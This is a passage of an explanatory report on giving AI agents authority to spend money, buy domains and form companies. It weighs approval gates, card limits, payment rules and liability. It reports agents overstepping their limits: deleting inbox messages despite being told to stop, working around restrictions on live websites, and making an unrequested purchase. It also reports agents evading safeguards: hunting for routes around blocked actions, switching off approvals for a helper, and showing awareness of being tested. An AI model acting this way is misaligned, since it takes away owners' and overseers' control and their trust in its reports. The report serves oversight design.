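Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Yan concludes that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

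The other case comes from Anthropic's own tests and staff use. In October 2026 the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure that doesn't depend on the model behaving better next time.

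### The model's judgment or a gate outside it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning how closely the model's behavior matches what people intend, the "primary lever" against misbehavior, with monitoring as an extra layer. The launch page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, invites users to delegate with greater confidence in the model's judgment.

A model can notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, and the step from Sol to Astra shows that training can remove most bad outcomes before anyone is asked anything. Models have also become better at resisting planted instructions. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, by sending them 50,000 simulated emails, about a third of which were attacks. None of the attacks succeeded, and in the runs that the testers inspected, the agents commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user.

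A gate adds more when the agent's missed questions cluster around its mistakes than when they fall at random. In the earlier company-filing example, with an owner who catches half of the wrong filings, a gate that always asks prevents an average loss of $37.50 per filing. An agent that asks before 92% of wrong filings prevents $34.50, so the gate adds $3. But if the agent asks before just half of its wrong filings, because whatever misled it about the filing also misled it about whether to ask, it prevents $18.75, half as much as the gate.

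Failures to ask seem to cluster in confusing or long tasks. The agent that deleted the wrong machines didn't see a decision to ask about, and Sol did worse in confusing tasks than in plain ones. Long jobs, such as a shop launch, seem to make it harder for agents to keep track of what the user has authorized. When OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks with shifting permissions, doubling the number of tasks in the middle from five to ten raised the share of runs with a moderate overstep from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the oversteps was severe.

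Test results may also make the model look better than it is. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the runs where either model showed this awareness didn't shrink Astra's lead, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

How often an agent oversteps can change when its model is updated. GPT-5.6 overstepped more than GPT-5.5, and Astra less than GPT-5.6. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that later in September OpenAI held back its next Astra model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. An owner who relies on the model's judgment has to reconsider the arrangement with each new version, while a rule that holds every company filing for approval works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

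An approval gate also needs a reasonably well-behaved model, because an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. When the environment blocked an action with a warning, Sol kept looking for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outer safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. When an automated reviewer refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

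Sign-off gates and agents that ask first work best together because they tend to fail for different reasons. If a gate covers 90% of the routes to an action and the agent asks before half of its wrong actions, the owner hears about 95% of the wrong actions, provided the failures are independent. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI combines alignment with sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

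An owner can require approval for actions that software can reliably identify, such as a call to a company-formation tool, and leave the rest to the model's judgment. The approval settings also need protection, since Astra switched off approvals for the helper it built. For example, a business that uses Stripe's approvals should add the optional rule that requires approval for changes to the approval rules.

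## Should an agent issue payment cards and spend on its own?

Giving an agent a card involves four decisions, which are easy to confuse because some products combine them. Someone has to create the card, set its limits, reveal its number to the agent, and make or approve each charge. An owner can leave some of these decisions to the agent and make the others themselves.

Creating a card does no harm until someone can spend with it. *Agent cards*, a guide from the business account provider Mercury, describes a system that separates creating cards from spending with them. An agent can create an ordinary virtual card but can't read its number. It can read the numbers of special "agent cards", but only a person can create those or change their limits.

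Spending limits cap the owner's losses only if the agent can't change them. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists the tools in a connector between Claude and a virtual-card service, including tools to create a card, reveal its number, change its spending limit and unpause it. Unless something outside the model requires approval for those tools, the agent can raise a $50 limit on its own.

Revealing a card's number to an agent lets it spend. In Stripe's *Issuing for your business*, creating a card and revealing its number are separate requests. Mercury warns that once an agent has the card details, they are stored in the customer's systems and the AI provider's. If a reusable card's number ends up in a log, anyone who reads the log can try to use it until someone cancels the card.

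### One purchase from request to cancellation

Link, the wallet that Stripe opened to agents in 2026, covers all four decisions with one approval. Suppose the agent wants to buy a $60 design for the shop's website. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* sets out the steps, which are available to customers in the US and Canada:

1. The agent files a spend request with the amount, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters. It can also list items, tax and shipping.
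2. The owner sees the request on Link's website or in its app and has 30 minutes to approve or refuse it. After that it expires.
3. If the owner approves, Link issues a one-time card number, so the agent never handles the owner's real card. In Stripe's sample response, the card is valid until 12 hours after the request.
4. The agent enters the number at the checkout. If the card issuer wants to check the cardholder's identity, the owner completes the check and the purchase resumes.
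5. The card can't pay twice. The agent can also cancel a request that it hasn't used.

If an agent has approval to spend $60 and shipping brings the total to $75, it has to request approval for the new total. Stripe doesn't guarantee the increase, but the original approval usually stays usable.

The agent writes the explanation the owner reads, so an agent that has misunderstood the job or is following planted instructions will probably make the purchase look right. The owner should look more closely at the seller and the amount than at the explanation. Link can build both of those into the card.

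Stripe's command-line tool stops waiting for approval after 10 minutes by default, but the owner has 30 minutes to approve. An owner who approves after 20 minutes may be approving a purchase the agent is no longer trying to make.

In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill announced Stripe's wallet and said that the person had to review every request. Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could buy without asking.

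Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes how a business that wants its own rules can create cards through the underlying service. When an agent tries to pay, Stripe first compares the charge with the card's limits. It can then send the details to the business's own software, which has two seconds to approve or decline. If the software doesn't respond in time, Stripe follows a preset choice. If the business hasn't set up this check, Stripe approves the charge automatically, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*.

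A person can't review a charge in two seconds, so a real-time check has to be a rule or an automated reviewer. A person can approve the spending earlier, usually when someone creates the card, or the software can decline the charge, ask a person and let the agent try again. If the preset response is "approve", every charge within the card's limits goes through whenever the business's software is down.

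### What card limits fail to stop

A single-use card can sometimes be charged more than once. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* explains that Stripe cancels such a card once it has approved a charge above $1. Smaller charges trigger cancellation only if the merchant collects the money, because many merchants use them to test whether a card works. Even after cancellation, a merchant can collect money without prior authorization, and card network rules require Stripe to pay. In Stripe's example, a single-use card pays $15 and then another $5, and the owner may have to dispute the second charge.

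Merchant restrictions often apply to a whole category, such as airlines or hotels. A card that works only at office suppliers will also work at a dishonest one. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, restrictions by individual merchant are still in private preview. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, already limits each agent card to one merchant, according to its *Agent Cards*. That limit is much tighter, but the agent can still buy the wrong item from an approved merchant, and a large online marketplace sells almost everything.

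Restrictions also block purchases the owner wants. The categories in Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* include computer network and information services, which could cover the shop's hosting provider. Ramp's agent cards don't support recurring charges, so they can't pay for most subscriptions.

A spending cap can allow more spending than its amount suggests. A new Stripe card with no limit of its own gets a default limit of $500 a day, which allows $15,000 over 30 days. The limit resets at midnight UTC, so an agent could spend $1,000 within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after. Stripe's running totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, so a burst of purchases might exceed the cap before the totals update.

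The final charge can be higher than the amount Stripe authorized, because merchants may add tips or fees later. Stripe gives the example of a $75 authorization that becomes a $92 charge. The business has 110 days after the charge clears to submit a dispute for the extra $17.

A cap on each card also doesn't limit the number of cards, so ten cards with $200 limits put $2,000 at risk. Stripe lets a business set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards, which is the better place to set an agent's budget.

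Expiry dates mainly protect against later misuse of a stolen card number. They don't prevent a bad purchase in the first minute after the card is issued. An expired card also doesn't end a subscription, since the seller may still have a contractual claim to the money.

Ramp's *Payments* describes another way for agents to pay besides cards, called x402, which draws on a separate wallet. The limits on the company's cards and funds don't necessarily apply to x402, so the owner has to decide separately how much to put in the wallet.

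### Who decides in each product

Mercury has people create cards and set their limits, and lets the agent make individual purchases. Ramp lets the agent create a card when it makes a purchase, for the amount the agent requests. The card expires after its first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. The money comes from a fund that the connected user can already spend from, and the fund's limits and approval rules still apply.

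Corpay, a business payments company, also lets agents create cards. *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company has to approve the agent first and that its existing card controls apply. The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI-driven payments* reports that the product also supports payments that no person initiates.

| Product | Who creates the card | What sets the limit | Approval of each purchase |
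|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Link, after the owner approves a purchase | The amount the owner approved | Always |
| Mercury agent card | A person | A daily, weekly or monthly limit set by a person | None within the limit |
| Ramp agent card | The agent | The amount requested, within the fund's limit | The agent should confirm first; the fund may require approval |
| Corpay Agent Card | An agent the company has approved | The company's existing card controls | Depends on the company's setup |

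In its purchasing guide for agents, Ramp tells them to confirm the merchant, total and funding source before they buy. Each card also has a cap, and the card network declines any charge even a cent above it. If the user approves $100 and the total comes to $106, the charge is declined, but the agent may create a new card for $106 without asking. It has to ask again only when the total is more than about 10% above what the user approved. At $112 it should ask, but the documented cap on the old card doesn't stop it from creating a larger one within the fund's limit.

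Whether creating a card needs separate sign-off depends on what the card can do. A one-time card for $60 at a named seller does little more than make that purchase possible, so one approval is enough for both. A reusable card lets the agent keep spending, so the owner should approve the card and any later increase in its limit. Freezing a card only reduces what the agent can spend, so an agent that spots a suspicious charge should be able to freeze the card immediately. Unfreezing it should require a person, as it does at Mercury.

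The owner can set an approval threshold for purchases within a reusable card's limit. Ramp's *Finance for companies that run on agents* shows a sample agent with a $10,000 weekly budget, five approved merchants and approval required for payments above $500. The decision rule that gave a $40 threshold earlier would give $500 for an agent that gets one purchase in 250 wrong. The owner of a new shop has no record yet to justify that figure.

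Stripe is stricter about moving money directly. Even when an agent acts through a user's login instead of its own key, a person has to confirm refunds, currency conversions and transfers within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Setting up a recipient doesn't require confirmation. That is reasonable because a recipient's details alone don't move money, but whoever confirms the payment should check them in case the agent entered the wrong account.

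### The cheaper supplier

An agent can stay within every limit on its card and still exceed its authority. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller, buying from that seller falls outside the approval.

Suppose the shop's owner approves a $400 order from its usual packaging supplier, and the agent finds the same boxes elsewhere for $320. The purchase is within the $400 cap and meets any restriction to packaging companies. But the owner knows the usual supplier's quality and delivery times, and may have promised it the order. A fraudster targeting the agent would also offer an unusually low price.

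A card that works only at the usual supplier would stop the agent from switching suppliers, unless the agent can create another card for the new supplier. Stripe's Issuing service offers a more flexible check. The business can attach the approved supplier's name to the card when creating it, and its software can compare that name with the merchant each time the agent tries to pay. This works only if someone records the supplier as a condition of the approval, not just as background.

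The owner can let the agent look for savings within set limits. An instruction such as "Buy 500 boxes for up to $400 from any of these three suppliers" lets the agent take the best price without asking again. If a seller outside the list offers a better price, the agent can send the owner the quote and ask for approval, which is much less trouble than a bad order.

Many companies already want more than a spending limit on outgoing payments. PYMNTS reported that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers (CFOs) require two approvals or a confirming phone call. In a separate study, 61% of firms kept real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that 52% of CFOs would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets. These figures describe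 company policy and willingness but don't measure how many bad payments the checks catch.

### The shirt

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the AI provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction.

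The purchase can go through because the user gave the agent general access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier. The retailer receives a valid access token but can't tell what the user instructed the agent to do today.

Luitel proposes that the AI provider turn the request into explicit limits, such as "no purchase", and have the user approve them. The provider would sign a record linking the user, the agent and the task, and every request would include the task's reference number. The retailer would check the limits before accepting the order, and each company would keep a record that reveals any later tampering.

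Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does some of this. Its records can show the limits the user approved and what each company saw. It doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes, however, that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

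An ordinary approval gate is much simpler and would have prevented the purchase. If the agent could pay only through Link, the user would have received a spend request for the shirt and could have refused it. Shared records are more useful when the owner has allowed the agent to buy without asking, because then the dispute is about what that permission covered. Shared records also require retailers, payment companies and AI providers to cooperate, while an owner can put an approval gate on a card today.

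### Who bears the loss

In the US, federal Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorized debit card payments and electronic bank transfers, and federal Regulation Z does the same for credit cards. A consumer who reports a lost debit card within two business days loses at most $50, and the limit for unauthorized use of a credit card is also $50.

If an agent exceeds its instructions, its spending probably doesn't count as unauthorized. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. The commentary on Regulation Z treats credit cards in much the same way.

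These texts refer to a person, so a consumer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover an AI agent. A bank could answer that the agent is only a tool and that the consumer made the purchase. Whether the agent is treated like a co-worker or a tool, the shirt's buyer pays, and would have to return the shirt or seek the money from the AI provider. The consumer has a better case when an outsider steals the card number or plants instructions that make the agent pay, because the consumer never gave that outsider authority.

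Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover a shop's business debit card, and the contract with the card provider matters more. Mercury holds its customers responsible for what their agents buy, just as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. Customers keep their normal dispute rights, and theft by an outsider goes through the usual fraud process. In the supplier case, the shop would most likely bear the loss. Whether the order binds the shop to the new supplier is a separate question of contract law.

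The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication before most online payments. The customer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The approval is valid only for a specific amount and payee, so an agent that switches to a cheaper supplier needs a new one.

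This works as an enforced gate if the agent doesn't control the phone or know the codes. But a bank can skip the check for online payments of up to €30, as long as the customer hasn't made too many since the last check. The shirt could easily fall under this exemption. The bank can also skip the check for sellers on the customer's trusted list and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee.

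If a European customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. The shirt's buyer would have a better argument than in the US, but would still have to rebut the claim that giving the agent access to the account was consent. A buyer who confirmed the payment on a phone would have a weak case, and one who gave the agent their security codes might have to bear the whole loss for gross negligence.

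Card issuers usually run these checks through a system called 3D Secure. Link passes the check to the customer. Ramp's agent cards don't support 3D Secure, which affects online purchases in the European Economic Area, the UK, India, Japan and Australia. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authentications* shows that a business issuing its own cards can decide when to ask the cardholder to verify a purchase, for example above a certain amount. A US business could use this as another form of sign-off at sellers that support 3D Secure.

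### Visa's position and JPMorgan's block

In June 2026 Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT so that the chatbot can shop and pay on users' behalf. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that Visa will handle disputes by essentially the same rules as for other purchases. It will consider whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said this might change if the consumer and merchant both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem".

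The shirt case is hard to settle under these rules. A refund seems fair because the consumer didn't mean to buy, but the merchant processed a valid order and has no obvious reason to pay for it. Forestell said Visa is changing how it records these transactions to prevent such problems. Better records would help show what went wrong, but someone still has to cover the cost.

Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. Forestell imagines an agent that offers to stop asking for approval after a thousand requests. A user who accepts should set a limit at the same time, because a thousand correct grocery orders are little evidence that the agent can choose a $2,000 laptop.

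JPMorgan Chase took a more restrictive position in November 2026. It blocks agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given them the card numbers, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

Ortutay and Sweet reported that banks have worried about fraud claims from agent purchases. A bank can't tell from a typed card number whether the customer, an agent or a thief entered it, or what the customer told the agent to do. The customer's everyday card may also have a limit of thousands of dollars, far more than most tasks need.

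However, a block also stops purchases that customers want. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase, and JPMorgan's customers lose one of those choices. Stripe's one-time virtual cards let agents buy without the customer's real number, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. Sellers therefore bear some of the cost of the safer method, and may respond by turning agents away.

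## Should an agent buy a domain on its own?

An agent can buy the shop's domain without a card. On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol, a common set of rules for software, that lets an agent buy a domain through the owner's Stripe login. Cloudflare (2026) demonstrated an agent that started without a Cloudflare account and finished with a working website at a new address. An agent can choose the domain name on its own, but several other steps need a person.

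### How the purchase works

1. The owner signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent requests a catalog of services and finds domain registration in it.
2. Stripe vouches for the owner's identity. If the owner's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one automatically and returns an access token that the agent can use. If an account exists, the owner sees a permission screen and decides whether to grant access.
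3. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the owner without showing the agent a card number. If the owner has no payment method on file, the agent asks for one.
4. Cloudflare registers the domain and charges for it.

A person acts at four points, but Stripe offers ways to get them out of the way early.

| Where a person acts | When it comes up | What Stripe's tool allows |
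|---|---|---|
| Signing in to Stripe | At the start | The owner can do it before the agent begins |
| Accepting Cloudflare's terms | Before the agent can use Cloudflare | An option accepts providers' terms without asking |
| Adding a payment method | If none is on file | The owner can do it before the agent begins |
| Granting access to an existing Cloudflare account | If the owner has one | The owner can do it before the agent begins, and access lasts until the owner removes it |

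Cloudflare requires a person to decide whether to accept the terms, but an agent can add the option that accepts them to its own command. The owner should therefore block that option.

Buying a domain has financial consequences, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to approve the purchase. Once the owner has completed the four steps, the agent can buy one domain after another without further approval. The walkthrough quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* is therefore only partly right to place the human steps at the points with legal and financial consequences.

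It may not be clear who controls the automatically created account. A commenter quoted by InfoQ recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to open accounts with another service that customers could reach only through Fly.io. Mestci (2026) reports in *Stripe*, a post for the hosting company Render, that accounts opened through Stripe's tool belong to the user. The owner should still log in to the new Cloudflare account directly once, because whoever controls it controls the shop's web address.

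### What the $100 cap limits

Stripe's default cap at launch, $100 a month per provider, is enough for 11 .com domains at Cloudflare's sample price of $8.57. The cap prevents a runaway agent from buying hundreds of domains, but an agent can still buy the wrong one.

Stripe's monthly spending caps apply to each provider separately. Its catalog now includes four domain sellers (Cloudflare, Spaceship, Squarespace and WordPress.com), so a $100 cap on each allows $400 of domains a month. To limit the total to $100, an owner has to set caps for the four that add up to $100.

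The cap covers spending through Stripe's payment token. Agents can also buy domains through Cloudflare's own registration service, which charges the Cloudflare account's default payment method. If the owner has a card on file there, a purchase made that way probably won't count toward Stripe's cap.

An agent may also be able to raise the cap. When a cap blocks a service, Stripe tells customers to raise it with a command in the same tool the agent uses. The owner should require approval for that command.

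Within those bounds, the cap seems to work well. If an upgrade would exceed the cap, the database company Prisma rejects it before changing anything. The default cap may vary, since Kernel, which provides browsers for agents, says it is "often" $50. Owners should choose their own figure.

The basic steps are the same as in April, but agents can now do more with domains. In *WordPress.com Is Now Available in Stripe Projects*, Kocer (2026) announced that WordPress.com began selling them through Stripe's tool in June. Cloudflare's *Simplifying domains for people and agents* (2026) announced on September 30 that agents can also transfer domains. According to Mestci, Stripe hadn't yet published the protocol when its product lead described it at a recent event, but planned to open it later in the summer.

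### The wrong name, and getting the money back

A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that the agent in the launch video took the wrong domain, superseal.cc, when the prompt had asked for superseal.club.

The owner usually can't undo a domain purchase. Cloudflare's *Create Registration* warns that the charge can't be reversed once registration succeeds, and GoDaddy's *Register a domain* has a similar warning.

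A domain purchase has a five-day window for fixing mistakes, but it mostly protects the seller. The *AGP Limits Policy and Draft Implementation Plan* from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, explains that this period was meant for correcting typos and other errors. If the registrar (the company that sold the domain) deletes the domain in time, the registry (the company that runs an ending such as .com) credits the registrar, within limits. Any refund to the buyer depends on the registrar. According to DomainDetails (2025), most registrars give refunds only within those five days, and renewals are typically non-refundable. Anyone can register the name as soon as the registry deletes it.

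Some names cost far more than $10 because the registry classes them as premium. A price cap works well for these. Cloudflare's service is stricter and doesn't currently let agents register premium names. Cloudflare instructs agents to show the user the price and stop.

Cloudflare sells .ai domains for at least two years at a time, so a price per year would understate the first charge. Its search results list registration and renewal prices separately, and the owner should see both.

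### Trademarks

An availability check shows that nobody has registered a name, but not that the shop may use it. Suppose the agent finds that a name one letter away from a well-known brand is available for $9. The purchase would pass every price test, but the brand's owner could then try to take the domain.

Most such disputes go through ICANN's Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy. The trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can then cancel the registration or transfer it. 10Corp's *ICANN Registrant Rights* also describes a faster suspension procedure for clear-cut cases under newer domain endings.

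An honest shop has a defense against a claim of bad faith, but it may still have to answer the complaint or change its name. Asking the owner to confirm doesn't solve this by itself, because the owner may not recognize the brand either. The agent can help by searching trademark registers first and including any close matches in the approval request.

### The name on the registration

The registrant is the person or organization that holds the domain. If the agent gives no contact details, Cloudflare uses the account's default contact, which for a shop could be the owner or a freelancer who set up the account. The owner should check the registrant at purchase, and again if a company takes over the shop. NameSilo, another registrar, tells holders to update changed details within seven days.

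The contact details also have to be true. GoDaddy warns that false information can lead to suspension, so an agent that fills a missing field with a made-up phone number puts the domain at risk. Registrars may email the registrant to verify the details, and 10Corp requires an answer within 15 days. If the agent entered an email address that nobody reads, the owner won't see the message.

Accurate contact details create a privacy problem if they become public, especially for someone who runs a shop from home. Cloudflare hides them by default, but some domain endings don't allow this. GoDaddy's guide describes turning privacy on after registration. Since nobody can make a published home address private again, the agent should ask before registering a domain without privacy, even if the domain costs only $5.

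### A lapse a year later

An unchecked renewal setting may cause the most expensive mistake. Cloudflare's registration service leaves automatic renewal off unless the buyer turns it on. This prevents charges for a domain the owner no longer needs, but someone has to remember to renew the shop's main address.

For generic endings such as .com, ICANN generally requires the registrar to warn the holder by interrupting service for at least the last eight days of the renewal period. Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, most registries then give the holder 30 days after deletion to restore the name through the same registrar, often for a fee. The website and email don't work during those 30 days. Country endings, including .ai and .io, have their own rules.

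After that, someone else can register the name. ICANN's compliance staff can't recover lost domains, according to ICANN's *Registrant Rights & Remedies* (2026).

Requiring approval for purchases doesn't prevent a missed renewal, because there is no purchase to stop. The owner should decide whether to turn on automatic renewal when approving the domain. Automatic renewal lets Cloudflare charge the account up to 30 days before expiry at whatever the price is then, but for the main address that risk is small compared with losing the domain.

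A buyer also can't move a domain from the chosen seller to another registrar in the first 60 days, according to *Grace Periods Explained*, a guide from the registry company Identity Digital.

### A price cap or the exact name

Under the decision rule, the agent should not ask about a $12 domain, because the rule counts only the purchase price. That is a fair estimate of the cost for a test site that the owner will abandon in a month. Waiting for an answer also risks losing the domain, since someone else can register a popular name in seconds.

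Asking is easier to justify for the shop's main web address. Suppose the owner notices the wrong name only after printing $300 worth of packaging. If, as before, we assume that the agent errs 5% of the time and the owner catches half of the errors, asking prevents an average loss of $7.50, well above the $1 cost of the question.

A domain name is also unusually easy to check, because the owner knows what the shop is called and can read the name in a second or two. If answering takes 20 cents' worth of attention and the owner catches 90% of wrong names, asking is worthwhile when a wrong name would cost more than about $4. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an owner who is already in the conversation should confirm even a cheap domain.

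Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026) advises that agents confirm the name and price before buying a domain, and Cloudflare's documentation instructs them to ask permission. But Cloudflare leaves the responsibility for this with whoever designs the agent. Its registration service needs only a domain name, so it does not enforce the instruction to ask.

OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), from a registrar that sells to agents, gives an example of a good request. The assistant repeats that the name is available, notes that it isn't premium, and gives the price as $10.39 for a year plus a $0.20 fee and card processing. The request would be better if it also included the renewal price.

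An owner who won't be available to approve a purchase can approve names in advance, for example by telling the agent to buy one of three names for up to $15 and then stop. A small program between the agent and the registrar can block any name that doesn't exactly match one on the list. This would have stopped the purchase of superseal.cc without anyone having to review it, even though the agent had misread or ignored its instructions. To enforce the price limit, the program has to look up the price itself just before the purchase, because a request to Cloudflare doesn't have to include the price of an ordinary name.

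The "then stop" matters because registration can be slow. If it takes more than about ten seconds, Cloudflare replies that the request is still in progress. An agent that mistakes this for a failure might buy the second name on the list as well. GoDaddy lets buyers attach a key to a request to prevent duplicate purchases, but the key wouldn't stop an agent from buying a different name.

If the owner has only asked for "a good domain", the agent has no approved name to check its choice against. It should suggest a few names and let the owner pick.

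### Changing a domain that is in use

A mistake in a new domain's settings, called DNS records, does little harm because the domain has no visitors or mail yet. Once the shop is open, those records direct browsers to the website and incoming email to the right server. An agent that replaces the mail record while connecting a new host could make customers' messages bounce.

Restoring the old record may not fix this right away, because other computers keep copies of DNS records for a while. An attacker also has reason to target these settings, since someone who receives the shop's email can use it to reset passwords on other accounts.

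Editing DNS records is free, so a spending cap doesn't prevent it. The same software often handles both domain purchases and DNS edits. Cloudflare's *Introducing cf* (2026) describes a command-line tool that covers Cloudflare's entire API, which does much more than buy domains. An owner who approves an agent for domain purchases should check whether its access token also lets it edit DNS records.

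Stripe starts agents in a development environment, separate from the live product, so that an agent that goes off course can't damage the live version. This safeguard helps less with domains than elsewhere, because a shop can have a spare database for testing, but its customers use only one address.

Until the shop opens, the agent can usually set up a new domain and add records to it without approval. After that, it should ask before transferring the domain or changing or deleting a website or email record. The request should show the old and new values side by side, and the agent should save the old values before making the change.

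Removing a service needs the same care. Stripe warns that its removal command permanently deletes the service in the provider's system. The tool normally asks for confirmation, but one option answers "yes" automatically, so the owner should block that option for any project with a live shop.

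## Should an agent form a company on its own?

Unlike a domain, which lapses if nobody renews it, an unwanted company keeps incurring taxes and filing duties until someone dissolves it. Yet an agent can now create a company in a single conversation. The formation service doola has a connector that lets an agent sign in and file to form a company in Wyoming. In July, doola (2026) announced that it also handles formation inside Ramp for Agents, where one prompt can start a company and set up its cards and bill payments.

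Most small shops would choose a limited liability company (LLC), which separates the business's debts from the owner's personal property and has few formalities. A corporation has shares and a board of directors, and suits founders who plan to raise money from investors.

### From the state to the bank account

An agent can prepare every step of the formation, but several steps need someone else's name.

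| Step | What an agent can do | Whose name it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a state and a company name | Research, propose and submit | No separate signature |
| Appoint a registered agent | Select and pay | A person or firm with an address in the state |
| File the formation document | Draft and submit | A signer, who in Delaware can be a company |
| Divide the ownership | Draft the agreement | The owners |
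| Get a tax number | Prepare the application | A human "responsible party" |
| Open a bank account | Prepare the application | A human whose identity the bank can check |

Ramp has its agents ask the owner for a state and three company names in order of preference. It suggests Delaware for most businesses, but that isn't always the cheapest choice. An LLC that runs a shop from California generally also has to register there and pay the state's minimum tax of $800 a year, even if the agent formed it in Delaware.

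Ramp files the first available name of the three, so the owner has in effect approved all of them. If none is available, Ramp's instructions have the agent invent three more, for example by adding "Group" or "Co", and resubmit. That step doesn't include asking the owner, so the shop could end up with a legal name its owner has never seen, unless the owner told the agent beforehand to stop and ask.

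A registered agent (the term is unrelated to AI agents) accepts legal papers for the company at an address in the state. Formation services usually supply one. Stripe includes the first year with Atlas, its formation service, and charges $100 a year after that. If the owner stops paying, the company can lose its registered agent, and a lawsuit may go unanswered because nobody passed on the papers.

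To create an LLC, an organizer has to sign and file a certificate of formation and certify that the information in it is accurate (Stripe, *Certificate of formation*). In Delaware, the signature also counts as an affirmation under penalty of perjury. But the signer can be a company, and the Atlas terms (Stripe, 2025) allow Stripe itself to sign for a new LLC. Delaware therefore doesn't require a human signer to form an LLC. A Delaware corporation does need at least one human, because every director has to be a natural person.

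Other places require more information. Washington, D.C., for example, requires the names and addresses of individuals who own more than 10% of an LLC or control it (National Association of Secretaries of State [NASS], 2025).

Mistakes about ownership are harder to fix than a bad company name. doola's chat collects the members and their shares after payment. If the agent lists the freelancer who built the website as a half owner, the shop's owner may need the freelancer's agreement to reverse it. An LLC with two owners also normally has to file its own partnership tax return. In a corporation, founders whose shares vest over time often want to file an 83(b) election, which can reduce their tax. They have 30 days to file it, and the IRS doesn't extend the deadline.

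Under US law, a company must name a human being when it applies for its employer identification number (EIN), the tax number it needs to hire staff. This person, called the responsible party, is usually the one who ultimately owns or controls the company. The law firm Foster Garvey explains that since May 2019 only individuals with a personal tax number can fill this role, so one company can't be another's responsible party. The IRS, the US tax agency, also rules out nominees, who have little or no control over the company's assets. It lets some founders abroad write "foreign" or "N/A" on the paper form instead of a US number.

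An AI agent can fill in the IRS application, but it can't be the responsible party. An individual with authority to bind the company has to sign the application, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*. The IRS lets a formation service apply online for the owner if the service has the owner's signed authorization. If the responsible party changes, the company has 60 days to report the change.

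US companies also no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The Corporate Transparency Act had required most small companies to do this, but U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the requirement was over. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it could return if they win. Older guides still describe the report, so an agent relying on one could ask the owner for passport details that are no longer required.

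Financial companies still ask who owns the business. Ramp asks about the officer who controls the company and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. A company can open some accounts before its tax number arrives. Stripe offers this through Atlas, and Ramp gives limited access until the number arrives.

### What the services leave to the founder

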